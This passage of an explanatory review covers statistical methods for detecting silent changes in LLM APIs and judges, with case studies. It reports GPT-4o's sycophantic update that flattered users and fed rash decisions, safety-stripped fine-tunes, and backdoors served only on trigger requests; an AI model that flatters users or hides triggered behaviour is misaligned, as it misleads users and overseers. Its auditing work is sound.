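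*AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools an agent chooses. Two choices count as similar only if the agent picked the same option for the same type of task, so the MMD is the squared distance between two lists of frequencies. If an agent with two tools goes from using the first 80% of the time to 30%, this squared distance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

### Ranking responses against a local copy

A dishonest provider can notice someone sending the same prompt over and over, and route those requests to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt to the API only once. They use ordinary user questions and compare the answers with those of a genuine copy of the model on their own computer:

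1. Send a prompt once to the API and 100 times to the local copy.
2. Score every response by its *log-rank*. At each position, the local copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the response, so a response made up entirely of top choices scores 0.
3. Find where the API's score falls among the 100 local scores, as a number from 0 to 1, breaking ties at random.
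4. Repeat this for 100 prompts and test whether the positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the two models are the same.

Zhu and colleagues averaged their test's power over the full range of 0 to 100% of API responses coming from an altered model. For a 4-bit version of Gemma, average power was 0.39, compared with 0.21 for the MMD test. For models with a hidden prompt that disabled their safety training, it was 0.86 to 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.82. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it was 0.05. A test at the 5% level rejects that often when nothing has changed, so in practice the test could not detect these versions.

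The rank test was less affected by formatting than the MMD test. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral on a Hugging Face service, the MMD test found a difference every time and the rank test found one 19% of the time. The service left out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test found a difference 21% of the time.

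As *DiFR* (2025) explains, Model Equality Testing needs only samples of text, while the rank test needs the reference model's internal probabilities. The rank test therefore works for open models but not for Claude, Gemini or most GPT models, whose weights are secret.

### Tracking the probabilities of the first token

A sampled answer shows only which token the model picked. Some APIs also return *log probabilities* (logprobs), the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a prompt consisting of the letter "x", request a single token, and record the logprobs that come with it. Their statistic is

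S = (1/n) × Σ |a<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>|,

where n is the number of different tokens that appear in the lists, and a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are the average logprobs of token i in the first and second samples. If three tokens move from averages of −0.5, −1.6 and −3.0 to −0.6, −1.5 and −3.4, S is 0.2. An API returns only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so when a token is missing from a response, the researchers give it the lowest logprob on that response's list. A permutation test then provides the p-value.

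Logprobs vary even when the model has not changed, so checking whether they are identical is not a reliable test. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Consecutive requests may also go to different chips. This variation is separate from the randomness in choosing a word, which comes after the model has calculated the probabilities.

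To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, keeping many of the changes deliberately tiny. They fine-tuned the models on 1 to 512 examples, either adjusting all the weights or using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. They also deleted some weights or added random noise to them.

They report how well a test detects changes as the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC). The curve plots the share of real changes that a test detects against its false alarm rate, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The AUC is the probability that comparing the original model with an altered one gives a larger test statistic than comparing the original with itself, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. This is NAP applied to test statistics instead of daily scores.

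| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The cost saving is clearer than the gain in accuracy, since the accuracy intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap. The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices and one response to each prompt every hour. Each test in the experiments compared two samples with ten responses per prompt, so collecting a new sample at the hourly rate would take ten hours.

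Model Equality Testing does worse here than its 77.4% power would suggest because many of these changes are much smaller than quantisation. Logprob tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was difficult to detect with all three methods, probably because it changes the weights far less. In one model, a single LoRA step changed them about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

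A high AUC does not guarantee a usable alarm. If the test statistic were normally distributed, with equal variance whether or not the model had changed, a test with an AUC of 0.915 would detect 62% of changes at a false alarm rate of 5%, but only 13% at 0.1%. Even at the 0.1% rate, a test that runs every hour would raise about nine false alarms a year on each endpoint.

### Logprob tracking on live endpoints

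For this reason, Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule when they monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average over 100 values.

Each window covers a full day, so a daily cycle should largely cancel out. But an S of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. A single step of fine-tuning would probably change them far less, so the live test is not as sensitive as the laboratory one. A gradual rollout could also go undetected, because the rule compares each day only with the day before.

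The rule flagged 37 changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open models, whose users might expect the most stability. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The 37 detections are therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and we don't know how many changes the rule missed.

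The main obstacle to wider use is that few APIs return logprobs. Of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, 164 (23%) returned them. The method also uses only the first token, so it can miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that shortens answers.

### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from text alone. They set the temperature to 0, so most prompts get the same answer every time, even after a slight change to the model. But for a few prompts, which they call *border inputs*, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and small variations in the arithmetic determine which one the model outputs. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which the model outputs the same token every time.

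Finding such prompts requires no knowledge of the model. The researchers send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They select five of these and collect 50 answers to each as a reference. At every later check, they send each of the five prompts three times and measure how far the answer frequencies have moved from the reference.

Using several prompts is important because three answers per prompt are few. If two tokens are equally likely and nothing has changed, the model gives the same answer three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. If the prompts are independent, the chance that this happens for all five is about 0.1%.

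On altered versions of nine small models, the method had an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost, and Model Equality Testing reached 0.88 at $67 a year. The $2.20 covers a complete test of 15 responses every hour, while the $0.14 a year for logprob tracking covers one response an hour, so the two methods cost about the same per response.

The researchers found border inputs on between 73% and 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how many requests they used. They also checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One matched a public announcement by the provider Together AI that it was redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A change counted as lasting only if it persisted for at least four days, so this rule cannot give an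 early warning.

A change can also break the ties that made it detectable, in which case the analyst has to find new border inputs before monitoring the new version.

### When a detected change is harmless

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the same prompts for every model, so it does not have to search for new ones. Each check takes 800 short requests. The system converts the responses to vectors, measures their distance from a baseline sample, and computes a p-value with a permutation test. It combines the evidence from successive checks using e-values.

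In trials with hourly checks, the system needed only one check to detect a new model family, a new version, different serving software or a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 the system flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to another company's hardware after a machine failed.

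Changes in the serving system may be almost continuous. OpenAI has attached an identifier to API responses that is supposed to show which configuration produced them. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent identical requests to six model names over two months and collected 69,600 of these identifiers. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different identifiers, and the most common one never accounted for more than 19% of responses. Four of the names were dated versions that customers expect to stay the same.

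OpenAI does not document exactly what the identifier covers, and a new identifier does not necessarily mean that the model behaves differently. The live logprob monitoring in 2025 flagged no change on any of 19 OpenAI endpoints, including one of these dated versions. This suggests that most identifier changes have little effect on the output, although the monitoring did not overlap with the period in which those changes were recorded, and it used a strict rule for flagging a change.

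A test of whether two distributions are *exactly* equal becomes more likely to reject equality as the sample grows, however small the difference. With enough requests, an analyst could probably get a significant result for almost any commercial endpoint, and the p-value would not show whether the difference was worth investigating.

### Testing one behaviour with a tolerance

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, address this by testing a single behaviour and choosing in advance how much it may change. A scoring program rates each response from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity (insulting or hateful language). The hypothesis of no change becomes

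D(P, P′) ≤ ε,

where P and P′ are the distributions of scores for the baseline and current models, D is a distance between them, and ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0, any difference in the scores counts.

The test is a betting method of the kind that stays valid however often the analyst checks. Both models answer each new prompt, and the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e<sup>ε</sup>,

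where b and b′ are the two scores. The function φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores distinguish the models. Dividing by e<sup>ε</sup> charges the gambler a fee on every prompt, so wealth tends to grow only if the difference is large enough to cover it. If φ(b) − φ(b′) were 0.1 on every prompt, wealth would reach $20, the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, after 33 prompts with a tolerance of 0.0038 and after 156 with a tolerance of 0.076.

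Richter and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models to remove their safety training. With its tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 responses, the test detected even the least altered Llama versions almost 80% of the time. When nothing had changed, it raised an alarm in fewer than 5% of runs.

They then trained Llama on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and all five versions became more toxic. One of them, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. With a low tolerance, the test flagged all five every time. As intended, the detection rate fell as the tolerance approached a version's actual distance from the original.

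Choosing the tolerance ε is the difficult part, because the distance is not in units an operator can readily interpret, such as toxic responses per thousand. Richter and colleagues based it on the distance produced by a change they considered acceptable. The value of 0.0038 is the distance that different sampling settings produce in the same model. For a test of translation quality, they used the distance between short prompts and prompts with worked examples. The test then nearly always detected a switch to a much better translation model within 100 samples. An operator could base ε on the distance between two past versions that users accepted, but would still have to judge separately whether a shift above ε matters to users.

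### What each kind of test misses

A test for toxicity is unaffected by a repair to the servers, but it also won't detect that a model has become worse at arithmetic. Tests of this kind need a reliable scoring program, which is hard to build for behaviours such as deception. Richter and colleagues also warn that these tests are not designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger.

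More sensitive tests can detect the training that installed a backdoor if it also shifted ordinary answers, but not if the provider uses the altered model only for requests that contain the trigger. They can also miss faults that affect few requests. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, a test of 250 requests would have included two affected ones on average.

| What changes | Sensitive test of all outputs | Test of toxicity with a tolerance |
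|---|---|---|
| New hardware slightly alters the probabilities | May raise an alarm | No alarm |
| The model becomes worse at arithmetic | Probably raises an alarm | No alarm |
| The model becomes much more toxic | Probably raises an alarm | Raises an alarm |
| A different model answers rare requests only | Probably no alarm | Probably no alarm |

Chauvin and colleagues propose running logprob tracking frequently and using its alarms to decide when to run more expensive behavioural tests. This is a sensible use of a test that costs cents a year, but the behavioural tests should also run on their own schedule. The harness changes that made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026 did not affect the API. A logprob test through the API would correctly have found no change, so it would not have triggered a test of Claude Code.

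## From a statistical shift to a claim about the AI system

A good test can show that a number has moved. The person running it usually wants to claim something more, for example that a model has become worse at programming. That claim needs an argument with several steps:

1. The metric moved by more than noise would explain.
2. The measuring procedure stayed the same.
3. The inputs stayed the same.
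4. The system's behaviour therefore changed.
5. The metric tracks the behaviour of interest, so that behaviour changed too.

Statistical tests address only the first step. Collecting more data does not help with the others, because a larger sample also makes the effect of a stricter judge or a new mix of users more statistically significant.

A public dispute in April 2026 shows how easily people skip the steps between a statistical shift and a claim about the AI system. According to VentureBeat (2026), the company BridgeMind said Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its benchmark for made-up answers, and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, replied that the first run had used six tasks and the second 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. These two figures must use a different score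 from the headline ones, since the 83.3% came from the same six tasks, but they show a fall of 2.2 points rather than 15.

### When the measuring procedure changes

The computing resources available during a test can change its result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The company kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied only the computing resources, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended limits to no limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict enforcement.

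Loosening the resource limits raised the success rate partly because fewer tasks crashed. When Anthropic raised the limits to three times the recommended level, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks. The success rate hardly moved, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points. The benchmark had become easier because agents could now install large software packages and run tests that needed a lot of memory. An operator who checks only the error log would miss most of the effect on the success rate.

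The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources, five times as much memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. But a 6-point effect is larger than the whole fall in the constructed series, so if an operator moved that daily test to a much smaller machine on the morning of day 9, an unchanged system could produce a similar fall. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences below 3 points on public leaderboards unless the test setups are documented and matched.

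An AI judge is also part of the measuring procedure. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that grade essays, found that all five changes of judge version it examined shifted the severity of the grades by more than chance would explain. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several judges grade the same research proposals, so any lasting difference had to come from the judge. The direction of the shift varied between judges. The new version of Qwen was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than the old one, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, by 0.45 standard deviations on a small set of proposals and 0.73 on a larger one.

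Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change in a judge, each with its own remedy:

- The whole scale shifts but the order of the items stays roughly the same. The analyst can convert old scores to the new scale, using items that both versions have graded.
- The order changes. The new version of Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. No conversion of the old scores can fix this, so the analyst has to regrade the old items or keep the old judge.
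- The judge stops distinguishing between items. The new version of Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. The analyst should not use it.

The average score can hide such changes. Over the larger set of proposals, Gemma's average moved by only 0.11 standard deviations, which is compatible with no change. Zhang and Yang therefore propose a check of about 200 judge calls on fixed items before any switch. They chose its thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the same thresholds gave plausible diagnoses for two later pairs of judges.

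A new grading prompt can have the same effect as a new judge. When Li prompted an unchanged model to grade more strictly, most average scores for an assistant's answers fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those for summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.23. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that even an unchanged judge can come to agree less with human graders because the cases it grades change.

### When the inputs change

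Suppose that three groups of users send a system 2,000 requests a week, and that its pass rate for each group never changes:

| Users | Pass rate in both weeks | Requests, week 1 | Passed, week 1 | Requests, week 2 | Passed, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 80% | 550 | 440 | 400 | 320 |
| Office workers | 60% | 750 | 450 | 640 | 384 |
| Programmers | 35% | 700 | 245 | 960 | 336 |
| All | – | 2,000 | 1,135 (56.75%) | 2,000 | 1,040 (52%) |

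The overall rate falls by 4.75 points, as in the constructed series, because programmers now send 48% of the requests instead of 35%. A test of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.003. The overall rate has changed even though the system has not. If the system had improved by 2 points for every group, the overall rate would still have fallen, to 54%.

The analyst can remove the effect of the mix by applying the shares from week 1 to the pass rates from week 2. This gives 0.275 × 80% + 0.375 × 60% + 0.35 × 35% = 56.75%, so the adjusted change is zero. The method works only for differences that the operator records. If programmers start bringing larger projects, their pass rate will fall, and the adjusted figure will fall too, as if the system had got worse.

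Changes in use seem to have contributed to complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the autumn of 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the Codex team's investigation, which began even though the product's main metrics showed no immediate sign of a decline. The team found several small faults but no single large cause. Users had also connected more outside tools, and more sessions were using compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that performance got worse with each compaction in a session.

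A fixed set of short test tasks would have missed all this. Compaction is a feature of the harness, so whether the inputs or the system had changed depends partly on how we define them. Either way, restoring an older model would not have helped the operator.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Even when the system's behaviour has clearly changed, the metric may not measure the behaviour people care about. The best-known dispute over this began in July 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people took this as confirmation that GPT-4 had got worse.

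In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answers "prime" gets a perfect score on such a test, and one that always answers "composite" gets zero, even if neither does any arithmetic. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only the default guess had changed between versions.

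Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the test. On this larger set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Answering "composite" every time would score 50%, and the June version of GPT-4 nearly always gave that answer.

The 84% seems to contradict the claim that the March version was only guessing, but the difference probably comes from the choice of composite numbers. Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, so that a model could not succeed by looking at the last digit. This rule excludes about 95% of the composite numbers in that range. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have recognised about 70% of the random composites. It could have done this by spotting small factors while still calling the difficult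 composites prime.

The June version had also stopped reasoning step by step when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that request, the score fell from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June, so about three quarters of the 33-point fall corresponds to the lost benefit of reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same loss of reasoning in their own test, but objected that the March version had usually listed the possible factors without dividing by them.

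Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's *capability* (what it can do) from its *behaviour* (what it does in response to a particular prompt). The revised figures are good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed and that, with this prompt, it became much worse at telling primes from random composites. They are weak evidence of a lost capability, because another prompt might have restored the reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the change is still a problem for a company whose product relies on the old prompt.

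The study's coding test had a similar problem. It counted an answer as a success only if the whole answer ran as a program, and the June version of GPT-4 had started adding text that was not code. The drop in the success rate matters to a developer whose software runs the answers directly, but it is weak evidence of whether the code itself was correct.

### Real changes that the metrics miss

The opposite error is to conclude from a steady metric that nothing has changed. The three harness changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026 affected different users at different times:

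| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Users who kept the default |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sessions resumed after more than an hour |
| Prompt line limiting answer length | 16 April | 20 April | Users of three Claude models |

As with the 2025 faults, the combined effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic says that at first neither its own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems, and the reasons differed between changes.

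Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower performance at the reduced effort setting. The company thought the time saved was worth it, and many users disagreed. The metric had changed, but the company misjudged how much the change mattered.

The bug passed code reviews and automated tests because it appeared only in resumed sessions. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from the engineers, who needed more than a week to find the cause. Resumed sessions are ordinary for some people, although Anthropic calls them a corner case. The programmer Simon Willison had 11 of them open when he commented on the report, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new sessions (Willison, 2026).

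The prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found the 3% drop only when they used a broader set of evaluations, and it appeared in one of them. A single poor result among many evaluations can be chance, but the drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance less likely.

BridgeMind announced its benchmark result on 12 April, after Anthropic had fixed the first two problems and before it introduced the third. Users were right that Claude Code had got worse that spring, but BridgeMind's comparison was not good evidence of the decline.

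An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when this fed their anger or encouraged rash decisions. The update passed testing because this behaviour scored well on the metrics. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users received the new version. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the evaluation and A/B test results. It completed the release on 25 April and began restoring the old version three days later.

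An A/B test can show that a new version causes users to give higher ratings, but not that its responses are better, because flattery can also raise ratings. The GPT-4o update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, so both the training and the A/B test could favour flattery. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company later added that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. Testing each change separately can therefore miss problems that appear only when the changes are combined.

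Other changes go unnoticed because nobody thought to measure them. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures more and more often in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the habit developed without a failing evaluation that pointed to a cause. Splitting the responses by personality setting was more informative. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as in all other settings. The company traced the habit to the training of that personality, which had accidentally rewarded such metaphors.

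### Designs that support a causal claim

A fixed test set works best alongside a fresh one, and *RADE* recommends testing every update on both. If scores fall on both sets and the measuring procedure is unchanged, this suggests that the system is the cause. A fall on the fresh set alone suggests that requests have become harder or that the system has a weakness the old tasks do not cover. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) notes that results for individual tasks can also reveal gains and losses that cancel out in the average.

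An *unchanged comparison system* helps distinguish changes in the test procedure from changes in the monitored system. The operator runs a second model through the same test software, on the same machines and with the same judge. The best choice is an open model on the operator's own hardware, which no provider can change. If this model fell by 4 points over the 16 days of the constructed series, only 0.75 points of the monitored system's fall would be left to explain. The comparison also adds noise. If the second model stayed level and its scores varied independently and as much as the monitored system's, the standard error of the 4.75-point fall would rise from 1.6 to 2.3 points.

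Investigators can also compare a product with its own older versions. In the Codex investigation, Tibo and colleagues ran evaluations on every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards, all on the current servers. The versions performed about equally on a number of evaluations, which made a faulty program update an unlikely cause. They also tested each type of hardware, found that some older machines did slightly worse, and removed them.

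Li's regrading of fixed, human-graded answers can also separate changes in the judge from changes in the product, because changes in the product cannot affect the judge's grades on those answers. If these grades trigger an alarm before the product's own scores do, or soon after, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge.

This works only if the operator regrades the fixed answers often enough. Li simulated a large change in the judge while the product stayed the same. With 200 fixed answers and one regrading for every five items, the rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on one dataset. With 50 answers and one regrading for every 20 items, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the alarm on the product's scores came too long before the alarm on the fixed answers.

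In a *staged rollout*, a small share of users receives the new version while the rest keep the old one. If the operator chooses these users at random, both groups send the same mix of requests on average, over the same days, and the same judge scores them. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5–10% of traffic and watching for 24 to 48 hours. This is enough to catch a large fault. But detecting a fall from 57% to 54% requires 4,300 requests per version, so at 5% of traffic the system would have to receive 86,000 requests in that time. A short trial can also miss faults that develop slowly or appear only in certain sessions. After the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence.

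If operators revert the change and the metric returns to its old level, that is further evidence that the change caused the shift. However, when operators revert after an unusually bad stretch, the metric can partly recover through regression toward the mean. Reverting and reapplying the change several times on random dates gives more convincing evidence.

A second fault can also make a reversal misleading. From 26 March to 7 April, Claude Code had both the lower effort setting and the bug that discarded reasoning. An engineer who restored the old setting then would have seen only a partial recovery in resumed sessions, and might have wrongly concluded that the setting was harmless. Removing prompt lines one at a time has a similar limit, because two lines may do harm only in combination.

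*Replication* tests whether a result holds for other tasks, dates or systems, and it often changes the estimated size of the effect. On the 48 proposals in Zhang and Yang's first comparison, the new version of Gemma seemed 0.30 standard deviations stricter, nearly three times the difference on the larger set. When Anthropic repeated its resource experiment on SWE-bench, the effect was in the same direction but about a quarter as large.

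Customers who cannot reverse a provider's update or choose who receives it can still replicate one another's results. If several customers with different tasks, harnesses and judges see their scores fall on the same date, the most likely common cause is the provider's model or servers.
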